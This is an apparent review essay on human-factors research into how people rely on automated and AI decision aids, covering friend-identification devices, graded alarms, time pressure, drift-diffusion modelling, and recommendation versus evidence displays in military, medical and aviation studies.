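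Ignoring one alert that turned out to be real doesn't prove carelessness, since any sensible policy of ignoring weak alerts will sometimes miss a real one. Bryant (2009), in *Combat Identification (15au)*, a summary of Canadian research on how soldiers tell friend from enemy, describes a better test. Researchers calculate the threshold that would give the best results, given how often enemies appear and how harmful each error is, and compare it with the threshold implied by the person's actual hits and false alarms. The difference shows whether the person gives the aid too much weight or too little. By a similar standard, the students who looked for the digit 3 gave the lights too little weight, since every group would have done better by obeying them and ignoring the images.

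Outside the laboratory, nobody agrees exactly how to weigh misses against false alarms, but a log of alerts still allows a rougher check on how people respond. Dixon's students accepted 93% of the correct alerts from the false-alarm-prone system and 35% of the false ones, so although they were slow, they were clearly looking before they decided. A person who rejects the same share of true and false alerts is not using any evidence to tell them apart. That is defensible if too few alerts are real to make checking worth the effort, but careless otherwise.

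AI detectors now in use can lead people either to discount alerts or to accept them. Most schools with gun detection software will probably never have a real gun in view, so their staff will see only false alerts and may learn to discount them. London's facial recognition alerts are almost always correct, so officers have little reason to ignore one and little practice at rejecting one. That may be part of why they spoke to most of the few people the system wrongly flagged.

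### Devices that identify friends

Armies have tried to reduce friendly fire with a device that recognises their own soldiers. An interrogator on the rifle sends out a laser signal, and a transponder on a friendly soldier's helmet replies. A reply is good evidence that the target is a friend. If there is no reply, the target may be an enemy, a civilian, or a friend whose transponder is broken. A soldier who takes "no reply" to mean "enemy" may shoot a civilian or a friend.

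The chance that a silent figure is an enemy depends on who else is around. Suppose 90% of friendly transponders reply. On a training range with 50 friends and 50 enemies, five friends and all 50 enemies stay silent, so 91% of the silent figures are enemies. In a town with 20 friends, 20 enemies and 60 civilians, two friends, all the enemies and all the civilians stay silent. Only 24% of the silent figures are enemies, barely more than the 20% among everyone present. The device works equally well in both places, but a soldier who learned to use it on the range would greatly overestimate the chance that a silent figure in the town is an enemy. The crew of the Vincennes made the same mistake when they entered the Airbus as "unknown, assumed enemy".

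Dzindolet and colleagues (2001) studied a simpler version of the problem. They showed 91 students 226 slides of terrain, some with a camouflaged soldier, and gave most of them an aid that was correct about 90%, 75% or 60% of the time. At every level, students followed the aid when it was wrong more often than they rejected it when it was right. A sensible user of a 90% aid would show the same pattern, because the best policy when the picture is unclear is to follow the aid, even though it is sometimes wrong. The pattern is a more worrying sign of overreliance at 60%, where the aid deserves much less weight.

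Telling people how reliable a device is seems to help them rely on it appropriately. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands (2009) gave 24 people a simulated shooting task with a friend-identification aid, and told half of them how reliable its "unknown" signal was. Those people adjusted their threshold to the aid's reliability more appropriately than the others did. According to Bryant, participants had difficulty estimating the reliability themselves. Their trust in the aid predicted how much they used it, but their beliefs about its reliability predicted this only weakly.

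The chance that an "unknown" signal indicates an enemy depends on where the system is used. A manufacturer can measure how often a friend's transponder replies, but the share of enemies among people who send no reply differs between a training range and a town. Soldiers therefore need to know both the reply rate and who else is likely to be present.

Doubt about a target's identity can also make people more cautious. Bryant and Smith (2009), in *Impact of Uncertain Cues on Combat Identification Judgments*, had people play an infantry soldier who should shoot only enemies, and in some rounds gave friends a feature that normally marked an enemy. In those rounds, players were still equally good at telling friends from enemies but needed more evidence before firing. The full report found that they more often failed to shoot enemies, with no change in how often they shot friends. Bryant's summary,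 published four months earlier, had reported that they shot more friends in such rounds.

Most of this evidence comes from simulators. In one live-fire experiment, *The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability*, twelve military police officers wore goggles that dimmed their view and fired rifles fitted with an identification system that was right either 100% or 60% of the time. Both the goggles and the system's reliability had significant effects.

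Jamieson and Hollands later tested a simulated rifle sight that draws yellow boxes around possible targets and doesn't depend on transponders. Motherboard reports that they told participants how reliable the sight was and whether it was better at detecting soldiers or civilians. People found targets much more often with the sight, and those who knew about its bias made more identifications in line with that bias. Jamieson regards imperfect aids as a net benefit if a human who understands their limits pulls the trigger. Better detection alone doesn't establish a net benefit, because it doesn't show how many harmless people the participants shot.

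### Graded alarms

Much of the cry-wolf problem arises because an ordinary alarm sounds the same for a strong signal as for a weak one. A graded alarm shows how likely the threat is, for example with a red light for "probable" and an amber one for "possible". Suppose the gun camera showed red for the strongest alerts and amber for the rest. With the thresholds from the earlier table, a million scenes would produce about 196 red alerts, 49% of them real, and about 900 amber alerts, 0.4% of them real. Without grading, only 9% of alerts were real, so a guard could justify no more than a look at each one. With grading, the red alerts may justify an armed response, and he can leave the amber ones alone.

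Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz (1988) tested the idea with people who did a tracking task while judging whether four numbers on a display indicated a problem. An automated monitor used colour or synthetic speech to show how likely a problem was. The graded alarms could help people divide their attention between the two tasks without necessarily adding to their workload. But Wickens and Colcombe found no benefit from three levels of traffic alert over two. An extra level is useful only if the person would respond to it differently.

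A graded alarm takes time to understand. People can take in a colour at a glance if they already know the code, but they have to wait for a spoken phrase to finish. A driver at motorway speed covers about 30 metres in each second spent working out what a warning means. The middle, amber level adds further delay if it prompts a check. Where there is no time to check, the designer should drop that level and set the alarm at the point where the person should act.

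## What time pressure does to the use of AI advice

Experiments only partly support the idea that people follow a decision aid more when they have less time to check it. The result depends on which time the experimenter limits. Some experimenters limit how long people can see the evidence but not how long they can take to answer, while others keep the evidence visible and limit the time to answer.

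Time pressure can limit how long people see the evidence or how long they have to answer. A police officer who only glimpses a face in a crowd has poorer evidence of their own, so the AI's advice deserves relatively more weight. When only the time to answer is short, people have the same evidence but less time to weigh it against the advice. The crew of the Vincennes, for example, could see the Airbus's altitude on their consoles throughout but had little time to think about it.

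### A short look at the evidence

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 members of the American public 78 pairs of faces, each for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, and asked whether both showed the same person. Participants gave a first answer, saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and then gave a final answer, with no deadline for either answer. The system was right 92.3% of the time, and participants were told this in the instructions.

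| Viewing time | First answer correct | Final answer correct | Gain from advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 14.8 points |
| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 13.8 points |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 12.2 points |

The first-answer figures are calculated from Hua and colleagues' averages for the two answers combined. Advice helped most after the shortest look, and it roughly halved the disadvantage of having only 2 seconds instead of 10. The difference in gain between those two conditions is statistically significant but small. An earlier version of the experiment, with an easier set of faces, showed the same pattern, but the difference was not statistically significant.

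At every viewing time, people using the aid did worse than the aid alone, which scored 92.3%. Judging from the totals, the aid was right in about nine out of ten cases where it contradicted a person's first answer, but people adopted its answer only about half the time. Their main mistake was trusting the aid too little, which matters for any safeguard that relies on people to override a machine.

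They were also poor at telling the system's good advice from its bad. When their first answer was a guess, they switched to the system's verdict on 30% of pairs when it was right and 33% when it was wrong. When they had felt definite, they switched on about 7% in both cases. They seem to have decided by how sure they already were, and with the faces gone they had nothing else to judge by.

It is less clear whether haste made people accept more of the system's errors. When the verdict was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its starting value after a 2-second look, 45% after 5 seconds and 31% after 10. The difference was not statistically significant, though the smaller fall after 10 seconds suggests an effect of haste. The test was weak because the system made only two errors in each block, which left roughly 115 correct first answers per condition that a wrong verdict could overturn. An experiment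 would need about twice as many to detect a difference of this size reliably.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) reports a more alarming result. People saw eight aerial pictures for 650 milliseconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to remember which it had carried. A robot gave a random opinion, which contradicted theirs half the time. They could then change their identification before choosing whether to fire a missile. The pictures went by in about five seconds, but people had unlimited time to deliberate.

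In the first experiment, 135 people reversed 58.3% of the identifications the robot disagreed with, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% to 53.8%. In the second, 423 people online reversed 67.3%, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%. The robot's advice was random, which lowers the accuracy of anyone who does better than chance and follows it, so the fall in accuracy adds little information beyond the reversal rate.

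Holbrook and colleagues call this overtrust, noting that the robot had introduced itself as fallible. But people never learned whether they or the robot had been right, and those in the online experiment rated the robot as better at the task than themselves. Someone who remembers the symbol correctly 65% of the time and thinks a partner does better should change their answer when the two disagree. The frequent disagreement was only weak evidence that the robot was unreliable. A partner who was right 90% of the time would have disagreed with the average person in the first experiment about four times in 12 trials, compared with six times for the random robot.

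The experiment is better evidence that people will believe a machine is skilled without grounds for thinking so. The machine's appearance and manner made little difference: people reversed 67.9% of identifications in response to a humanoid robot that talked and gestured, and 65.1% in response to a plain device that showed its verdict in a text box. They were more reluctant to reverse an identification of civilians than one of enemies, which gives some protection against bad advice to fire.

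The experiment can't show how much haste affected the results, because everyone saw the pictures for the same length of time and nobody had a deadline. Holbrook and colleagues also say that the task did not model real military targeting, and they recommend repeating the work with soldiers, police and emergency medical staff.

### The pull of whatever came first

Two studies of time pressure seem to contradict each other. In *Deciding Fast and Slow* (2020), Rastogi and colleagues varied how long online workers had to make predictions while seeing an AI's answer. More time helped them move away from that answer and use their own knowledge. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration* (2023), Cao, Gomez and Huang found that people were more likely to follow the AI when they had longer to make a final decision.

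The results differ because Rastogi's workers saw the AI's answer first, while Cao's participants committed to their own answer before seeing the AI's. Psychologists call the pull of an early piece of information anchoring. People start from the anchor and adjust away from it as they think, but they tend to stop too soon when time is short. Time pressure therefore keeps people close to the AI's answer if they saw it first, and close to their own if they had already formed one. In Cao's experiments, however, the effect of shortening the time to look at the evidence depended on the task.

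*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) compared the two orders directly. Participants played doctors to sick aliens and used a list of rules to match medicines to symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but acceptable one 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. The puzzle stayed on the screen, so the time pressure applied to answering. Half the participants saw a clock with a recommended time of 60 seconds per alien, which turned red when they overran. The table gives results from the main experiment, with 316 participants. The best medicine scored 1 and the inferior one 0.5.

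| When advice came | Clock | Average score | Seconds per alien | Followed the AI when it was wrong or inferior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | No | 0.66 | 86 | – |
| Never | Yes | 0.51 | 44 | – |
| With the puzzle | No | 0.77 | 76 | 41% |
| With the puzzle | Yes | 0.74 | 41 | 59% |
| After a first answer | No | 0.79 | 79 | 36% |
| After a first answer | Yes | 0.76 | 55 | 44% |

When people saw the AI's advice with the puzzle, time pressure raised overreliance from 41% to 59%, as anchoring predicts. When they saw the advice after giving a first answer, time pressure should have made them more likely to keep that answer and so rely less on the AI, but overreliance rose slightly. This is probably because time pressure also rushed the first answer, and people don't stick to a rushed answer as firmly. Swaroop and colleagues did not time the two stages separately, so they couldn't test this explanation.

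Under time pressure, people who saw the advice first overrelied on it more than those who answered first, but this barely lowered their scores because the AI was usually worth following. They also spent 14 fewer seconds on each alien, so they earned roughly 1.1 points a minute, compared with 0.8 for those who answered first. Without time pressure, both groups earned about 0.6 points a minute. A clinic with a long queue would do better to show the advice immediately. Asking for a first judgment makes more sense where a single wrong decision can kill someone, provided that the person's unaided judgment is good and there is time for it.

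In many split-second decisions, people have no time to form their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice, because the threat and the machine's label for it reach them together. Asking for a first judgment has another drawback, because people also anchor on their own mistakes, as the Vincennes crew did with a sailor's "F-14" label.

Whether AI advice should come before or after a person's own answer depends on the person. Swaroop and colleagues divided people by how often they had followed poor advice. On hard puzzles under time pressure, those who followed it most scored about 55% when advice came first and 70% when it came after their own answer. The others did equally well either way and were faster with the advice first. People's reliance on the AI in the first ten minutes predicted their reliance in the next ten. An organisation could therefore use training sessions to identify people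 who follow advice too readily, though the comparison of the two groups was exploratory and would need to be repeated first.

People can also keep rushing after time pressure ends. In another experiment, Swaroop and colleagues gave 159 people alternating five-minute blocks with and without time pressure. People who had worked under time pressure kept the same pace after it was removed. This may be why the experiment found no significant rise in overreliance under time pressure, since people were also rushing in the blocks without it. If the habit carries over to real work, staff who are often rushed may not check advice more carefully in quiet hours.

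### Advice as a head start

The drift-diffusion model gives a more exact account of why haste magnifies the effect of advice. The psychologist Roger Ratcliff proposed it in 1978 to explain how people choose quickly between two answers. Evidence builds up with a good deal of random noise, like a marker that wanders along a track while drifting towards the correct end. The person decides when the marker reaches either end. Clearer evidence makes the drift stronger. A person in a hurry settles for less evidence, which shortens the track, so the marker reaches an end sooner but is more likely to reach the wrong one.

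In this account, advice moves the starting point. Someone who has just read "threat" on a screen begins nearer to that end and needs less evidence to get there. Let v be the strength of the drift, a the length of the track and z the distance from the starting point to the wrong end. With the noise set at one unit, the chance of a wrong decision is

(e^(−2vz) − e^(−2va)) ÷ (1 − e^(−2va))

In a hypothetical example, the drift is 1, the track length is 3 for an unhurried person and 1.5 for a hurried one, and advice moves the starting point by 0.5 for both. Without advice, the marker starts in the middle, and the hurried person decides in about a third of the time the unhurried person needs.

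| | Wrong without advice | Wrong after correct advice | Wrong after wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unhurried | 5% | 2% | 13% |
| Hurried | 18% | 3% | 59% |

The head start is the same size in both rows but covers a larger part of the shorter track. So under time pressure, correct advice prevents more errors and wrong advice causes many more. The same logic applies to the larger gain that Hua and colleagues found after a 2-second look, although people in their experiment had less evidence to accumulate and did not have to lower the amount they required before deciding.

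A person who weighs evidence perfectly would give exactly this head start to an aid that is right 73% of the time, so moving the starting point is not in itself a bias. Averaged over the aid's good and bad advice, the hurried person would still be wrong 18% of the time but would decide in about half the time. The results were similar under time pressure in Swaroop's study, where people who saw advice first followed more of the bad advice, finished sooner and scored about the same. A head start is a mistake only when it is larger than the aid's accuracy justifies. If the aid were right only 60% of the time, the same head start would raise the hurried person's error rate to 25%, and they would do better to ignore the aid.

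Even when people are right to lean towards an aid's advice from the start, doing so changes the pattern of their mistakes. Ten guards working without an aid make errors in different places, but when they share an aid and have little time, they tend to make the same errors it does. A second guard with the same display is therefore less of a safeguard than he appears.

Advice could also change how people read the evidence that follows. In the model, this would alter the drift, and more time would not undo the damage because each new piece of evidence would be distorted too. Experimenters can distinguish a distorted reading from a head start by comparing fast and slow answers, since only the effect of a head start fades in slow answers. Rastogi's finding that extra time reduces the AI's influence fits a head start. The petty officer on the Vincennes who called out a descent while his console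 showed a climb fits a distorted reading better. The model works best for choices that take a second or two, whereas a decision to fire a missile usually involves several judgments in a row.

### Pathologists and cadets

Most of the people in these experiments were novices, and training could make people either better judges of advice or quicker to act on it. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) tested 28 pathology professionals, most with more than 15 years' experience. Each estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimate beside each image. For half the images, a 10-second countdown limited the time they had to look and answer.

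The AI made the estimates more accurate on average. The countdown raised the average error from 13.6 to 15.3 percentage points without the AI, and from 11.7 to 12.2 with it. Rosbach and colleagues measured reliance by how far the second estimate moved from the first towards the AI's, on a scale from 0 (no movement) to 1 (full adoption). The countdown raised reliance from 0.48 to 0.54.

They also counted harmful changes. Some genetic tests need a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so an estimate on the wrong side of that line can spoil the result. Pathologists switched from the correct side to the wrong one after seeing a wrong AI estimate in 19 of 280 judgments (7%), both with and without the countdown. The countdown did seem to make these errors larger, from an average of 19.4 points without it to 27.8 with it, though 19 cases in each condition are few. Across both conditions, AI advice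 led pathologists to switch to the wrong side more often (38 times) than to the right one (29 times), even though it improved the average estimate.

The two-week gap makes these numbers harder to interpret. A pathologist who sees the same image twice will often give two different estimates even without advice, so some of the 38 harmful changes would probably have happened anyway. Hurried estimates also vary more, which could explain part of the rise in reliance.

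More experienced professionals relied less on the AI. Each step up the experience scale (under 5 years, 5 to 10, 10 to 15, over 15) was associated with a 0.06 lower reliance score. Relying less on the AI can help experts avoid its bad advice, but it can also make them miss out on its good advice.

Kahn and colleagues compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. The public sample came from Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), which reported the same experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from its wings and tail. They then received an opinion from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

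After adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI, wrong advice from the AI led cadets to switch to the wrong answer in 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the public. In practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of aircraft correctly and the public 52%, barely better than chance. Someone who is guessing loses nothing by taking advice, so some of the public's switching was reasonable, although adjusting for practice scores did not remove the gap.

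The cadets also paid more attention than the public did to what they knew about the adviser. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as having undergone extensive testing and training, and in 4.6% when this was described as still under way. The public switched at almost the same rate for both, 11.7% and 11.4%. The cadets used the information about testing sensibly, and if people learn it beforehand, they don't have to spend time reading it when they decide.

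Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice at about the same rate, 44.4% for cadets and 45.1% for the public, and conclude that training did not reduce excessive distrust. These figures probably don't measure rejection. The cadets' percentage is based on 516 trials, about the total number of easier trials with AI advice (236 cadets, five trials each, AI advice in 44% of trials). It therefore seems to include trials in which cadets were right from the start and had no reason to switch.

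It is also unclear which part of the cadets' background helped them. They knew more about AI than the public did. Horowitz and Kahn found that people with a little knowledge of AI relied on it too much, while those with the most were better calibrated. The cadets also took part in 2025 and the public in 2022, before most people had used a chatbot. Because everyone who received advice worked under a time limit, the comparison can't show whether training protects people against haste in particular.

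### Which claims about overreliance hold up

There is fairly good support for the claim that time pressure makes people rely more on AI advice when they see it before forming a view, or have had only a brief look at the evidence. But people who have already committed to an answer tend to keep it when they must then decide quickly. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier research on automation also had mixed results, with dependence rising under time pressure in some experiments and falling in others.

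The claim that time pressure makes people accept more of a machine's mistakes has less support. Swaroop's main experiment found a clear increase, but its puzzles took most of a minute. Hua's experiment had too few machine errors to settle the question, and the pathologists accepted no more of the machine's mistakes with the countdown than without it.

People can trust a poor AI aid too much and a good one too little for the same reason: they go by how sure they feel and can't tell when the machine is right. The claim that people simply defer to AI is wrong as a general rule. Holbrook's participants came closest to deferring, with a weak memory to go on and no way to learn how good the robot was. Hua's participants knew that their aid was right 92.3% of the time and still overruled it far too often.

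None of these experiments tested the same trained people both with seconds to act and with ample time, in a task where a mistake could kill. An organisation that uses an AI aid for such tasks could run much of that comparison in a simulator. It would have to plant enough wrong advice to measure how often people accept it, but keep the share of wrong advice realistic, because people who meet an error every few minutes will start checking in a way that they wouldn't at work. If the aid is rarely wrong, this takes many trials.

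## Recommendation, evidence, or both

Almost every AI in the time-pressure experiments gave people an answer, such as "hostile" or "same person". Designers have other options. When ice forms on an aircraft coming in to land, for example, a decision aid can tell the pilot what to do ("lower the nose, add power"), show what is happening ("ice on the wing"), or do both. The instruction is a recommendation, which older papers call a command display. The description is an evidence display, which they call a status display.

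Whether an output is evidence or a recommendation depends on the decision. "Ice on the wing" is evidence for a pilot choosing how to move the controls, but it would be a recommendation for an engineer who only had to decide whether there was ice.

### What each form leaves to the person

A pilot who sees only "lower the nose" and wants to check it has to work out what conditions would make that the right action, then find out whether they hold. *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024) describes this as backward reasoning, because the person starts from the conclusion. It takes a lot of work, and the person can miss whatever the system left out, since nothing in the recommendation points to it. With an evidence display, the person reasons forward from the situation to the action and can add what they know from elsewhere.

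The argument for recommendations is that they save time. Someone with two seconds to decide may not be able to read and combine several values. Collision-avoidance systems in airliners therefore give pilots a command such as "climb". But a recommendation saves the most time when the person does not check it, and then they will follow it even when it is wrong.

A recommendation also depends on a threshold for turning a probability into an instruction, and someone must set it in advance by deciding how bad each kind of error is. An evidence display leaves that judgment to the user, who may not want to make it. In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025), emergency physicians commented on mock-ups of a display for treating injured children. One said that a "medium risk" label would leave them wondering whether the system was recommending the treatment. In a survey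 at the same hospital, 17 of 19 physicians wanted such a system to recommend interventions, and 15 wanted to see the patient information behind its output.

### Pilots in icing conditions

Sarter and Schroeder (2001) tested the two forms on pilots, using a simulated "smart icing system". *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) explains why pilots might need one. Ice changes how an aircraft flies, but the change is hard to feel, and existing sensors mostly detect the ice, not its effect. The flight recorder of an airliner that crashed near Roselawn, Indiana, in 1994 had logged 96 measurements, many of them relevant, but the crew could not access them in time. The proposed system would estimate the effect of ice from changes in how the aircraft responded to its controls. It could also be wrong, since in Bragg and colleagues' simulations, long, slow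 waves in the air could reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice.

In Sarter and Schroeder's experiment, 27 pilots flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had an evidence display and nine had a recommendation. When the information was accurate, both forms helped pilots handle the ice. When it was inaccurate, aided pilots did worse than those with no aid, and the harm was greatest with recommendations and when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

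The evidence display therefore reduced but did not eliminate the harm from bad information. It showed the system's reading of the situation, and a pilot who can't feel what the ice is doing has little to compare that reading with. A naval officer whose evidence display showed a wrong altitude would have the same problem.

Sarter and Schroeder concluded that evidence displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. As a general rule this is too strict. Let r be the share of cases in which the aid is right, G the extra benefit of a recommendation over an evidence display when the aid is right, and L its extra harm when the aid is wrong. By the same arithmetic as the rule for acting, the recommendation is the better choice when

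r > L ÷ (G + L)

If the extra harm is four times the extra benefit, G, recommendations are better when the aid is right more than 80% of the time. The two forms break even at 100% accuracy only if G is zero. G may well have been small in the icing experiment, where accurate evidence also helped. It is larger when people have no time to read the evidence.

How long that takes depends partly on the design of the display. Coury and Boulette (1992), in *Time Stress and the Processing of Visual Displays*, trained 20 people to identify the state of a system from four readings, shown either as numbers or as the shape of a polygon. They then cut the viewing time to as little as a quarter of what each person had needed in training. Performance under these limits depended on both the format and how clearly the readings indicated one state. Coury and Boulette also describe an earlier experiment without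 such limits, in which people were faster with the polygon when all the readings fitted one state, but faster with the numbers when some readings were uninformative and had to be ignored. A shape display may therefore be slowest to read in ambiguous cases, where people most need help.

### Injured children in a simulated emergency

Mastrianni and colleagues tested both forms on experts under time pressure. In an online experiment, 35 clinicians from six American health systems, all trained in treating severe injuries, each worked through 12 cases based on the records of a children's hospital in Washington. For each case, they decided whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. The researchers chose cases in which a statistical model put one of the two decisions near the borderline. One clinician had technical trouble, which left 816 decisions from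 34 people.

In each case, a voice read out the ambulance crew's report, the vital signs and the examination findings over about 90 seconds. The clinician could answer at any point until 30 seconds after the reading ended. That is more time than most split-second decisions allow, but the evidence arrived piece by piece under time pressure, as it does in a real emergency.

Clinicians had no AI in three cases. In three others, a display collected the findings as the voice reported them, marked the abnormal ones and used colour to show whether vital signs were changing. In the remaining six, the same display added a risk estimate and a recommendation for each decision once the voice had finished. The researchers simulated the AI and made three of each clinician's 12 recommendations wrong. They warned the clinicians that the system could make mistakes but did not say how often.

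| Support | Correct when the final answer came during the spoken report | Correct when it came afterwards | Odds of a correct decision, relative to no AI (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56% | 55% | 1 |
| Evidence | 55% | 65% | 1.26 (0.79 to 1.98) |
| Evidence and recommendation | 64% | 68% | 1.80 (1.21 to 2.70) |

Clinicians made more correct decisions when they saw evidence with a recommendation than when they had no AI. The odds ratio was 1.80, but the share of correct decisions rose only from about 56% to about 65%. It is unclear whether evidence alone helped, because the interval runs from moderate harm to nearly double the odds of a correct decision. It is also unclear whether adding the recommendation was better than showing the evidence alone (odds ratio 1.44, interval 0.96 to 2.14). Neither form made the clinicians slower.

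The recommendations themselves changed few answers. In 134 of 408 decisions, about a third, the clinician had answered and moved on before the recommendation appeared. Clinicians changed a wrong answer they had already given in 15 of the 66 cases where a correct recommendation contradicted it, and changed a correct answer in 2 of the 31 cases where a wrong recommendation contradicted it. They were better at telling good advice from bad than the people in the face-matching experiment, but they left most of their own mistakes uncorrected.

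These few changes can't account for the whole improvement. Clinicians saw the same display in both conditions during the spoken report, before any recommendation appeared. Yet final answers given at that stage were correct 64% of the time in the recommendation cases and 55% with evidence alone. Some of this gap arises because the 64% excludes people who later changed a wrong answer. The rest may be chance, or clinicians may have listened more carefully when they expected the system to challenge them. The odds ratio of 1.80 therefore supports combining a recommendation with evidence more strongly than it supports the recommendation itself.

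Eighteen clinicians said they had considered the recommendations, and twelve said they had ignored them. One emergency physician found a conflicting recommendation useful even if it was wrong, because it made them stop and think. Few doubted the evidence display, which one resident called "pretty objective". Trusting it was also risky, because it showed which findings were normal but not which ones the team had yet to collect. A child with a row of normal readings could therefore look safer than the evidence justified.

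### Advice that comes too early or too late

In about half of all decisions, the clinicians first answered after hearing the vital signs but before the examination findings. They later changed their first answer in only 11% of all 816 decisions. An aid that gives its recommendation only once it has all the information will therefore often give it to someone who has already decided. If it gives the recommendation sooner, it has less information and will be wrong more often.

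Early advice can help as much as more accurate late advice because more people are still open to it. Suppose clinicians are right 56% of the time on their own and adopt the aid's answer whenever they are still open to advice. After the vital signs, the aid is right 65% of the time and 80% of clinicians are still open. At the end, it is right 80% of the time but only 30% are open. The early recommendation (0.8 × 9) and the late one (0.3 × 24) both raise accuracy by 7.2 percentage points.

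The early recommendation has drawbacks that this sum leaves out. A team that hears "transfuse" starts preparing blood, and people who see an answer before forming their own tend to stay close to it. If the aid reverses its recommendation a minute later, the team has to stop the preparations and move away from the first answer. A ship's crew may have only a minute or two to make the same trade-off, since each new radar reading improves the identification but leaves less time to act on it.

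Mastrianni and colleagues suggest easing the dilemma by having the aid help people decide whether to wait. It could show how likely a missing test is to change the recommendation, how long the result will take and how the patient's condition might change in the meantime. A surgeon deciding whether to operate before a brain scan needs roughly those facts. Someone with five seconds to act can't weigh them, so in that case the designer has to decide in advance how much evidence is enough.

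Research on slower decisions suggests giving support at a point between the two extremes. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared an AI that recommended investments with one that commented on a plan the person had already written. People who received comments built slightly better diversified portfolios with fewer trades, but some found it hard to accept suggestions once they had settled on a plan. *Augmenting Human Cognition With Generative AI* (Zhang and Reicherts, 2025), a review of this and related work, proposes giving support while a person is still weighing a rough idea. Investors may spend minutes doing this, but the fire officers Klein interviewed often knew what to do as soon as they recognised a situation, which leaves almost no time for advice.

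### Support that starts before the emergency

An aid can avoid part of the dilemma by starting before a decision is needed. Zhang and colleagues tested this on diversions, in which a crew has to choose another airport because of a fault, a sick passenger or a closure. Pilots usually have minutes to choose, but they prepare throughout the flight by keeping a fallback in mind.

The researchers put 32 professional pilots in an Airbus simulator, in four groups of eight. All had a tablet with a table of nearby airports. For the first group, the tablet recommended up to three airports once an emergency occurred. The second group had continuous support, meaning the table was also available during normal flight, with problems such as strong crosswinds marked in yellow or red, but the tablet never recommended an airport. The third group had continuous support in normal flight and recommendations in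 an emergency. The fourth group had a plain table that was available only in an emergency.

Each pilot flew three scenarios. In the last, a power cut closed Hamburg airport and the system recommended Hanover. It did not account for other Hamburg-bound flights, which would also divert to Hanover and fill the airport. The researchers counted the pilots who chose Hanover without thinking about traffic.

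| Support | Chose Hanover without considering traffic | Average time saved after an engine failure, compared with the plain table |
|---|---|---|
| Plain table | 1 of 8 | – |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 | 85 seconds |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 | 99 seconds |
| Both | 3 of 8 | 119 seconds |

Recommendations alone made this oversight significantly more common than the plain table did. Zhang and Reicherts later wrote that continuous support led to less overreliance than recommendations, but the experiment is too small to show this. With eight pilots in each group, a gap of six versus four or larger would arise by chance about three times in ten.

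Continuous support also influenced pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways in red at several airports, including Berlin, a good alternative to Hanover. Pilots who saw the markings judged the runways harmless but found the red hard to ignore, whereas pilots with the plain table barely mentioned the wet runways. Like a recommendation, a coloured warning has a built-in threshold, and it can steer people without naming an answer.

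Recommendations were no faster than continuous support in any scenario, although the researchers had expected them to be faster and to cause more overreliance. When a passenger had a heart attack over the Atlantic, pilots with both forms of support decided 82 seconds sooner on average than pilots with recommendations alone, a difference of borderline significance. Many of the pilots with both had already picked Casablanca as the place to land in an emergency, and the recommendation confirmed their choice. Pilots who saw the recommendation without that preparation had to check it before deciding.

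Preparation helped less when events interrupted it. After the engine failure, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine while the aircraft flew on, and then had to reorient themselves. Before the Hamburg closure, they had prepared for an urgent landing, which was the wrong plan because they had plenty of time. In interviews, 30 of the 32 pilots said the system's main benefit was having so much information in one place. Eleven pilots either rejected recommendations or found them unhelpful. Newer cockpit prototypes still rely on recommendations. *LeRAAT* (2025) describes one that uses a large language model to advise pilots in a flight simulator, for example on which airport suits a particular fault and the current weather.

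The same approach could help people with much less time. A ship's crew that keeps track of scheduled flights before anything approaches has no more time to decide when a radar contact turns towards the ship, but it has less to read because it has already done part of the work.

### A shift in the threshold

A recommendation can change which errors people make even if it doesn't change how many. In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) had 290 people judge whether a set of 16 words contained a particular theme, with simulated AI support that was right 70% of the time. People who received only a recommendation took 29 seconds on average, while those who had tools for exploring the evidence but no recommendation took 48.5 seconds. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the two groups.

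AI assistance lowered the amount of evidence people needed before they accepted a theme. Benk and Miller measured this with the criterion from signal detection theory, which is zero for someone who leans neither way and positive for someone reluctant to say yes. The criterion was 1.16 without AI, and it fell by 0.19 with a recommendation, by 0.21 when people could also explore other interpretations, and by 0.34 when the recommendation came with an explanation. Adding evidence to a recommendation therefore did not cancel the recommendation's effect on the criterion.

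With evidence alone, the criterion fell by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. Benk and Miller conclude that this design preserves people's own standards. But the gap between evidence alone and a bare recommendation is only 0.10, less than twice its likely standard error, so the experiment does not firmly establish that the two differ. The difference between evidence alone and explained recommendations is much clearer.

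Benk and Miller call the shift a hidden bias and warn that it could lead to more false accusations in forensic work. But people without AI were very reluctant to accept a theme, so a lower threshold would help where false negatives are the worse error. The danger is that the threshold moves without anyone choosing to move it. An organisation can catch this only if it records false positives and false negatives separately, because overall accuracy may stay the same.

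### Which form suits which decision

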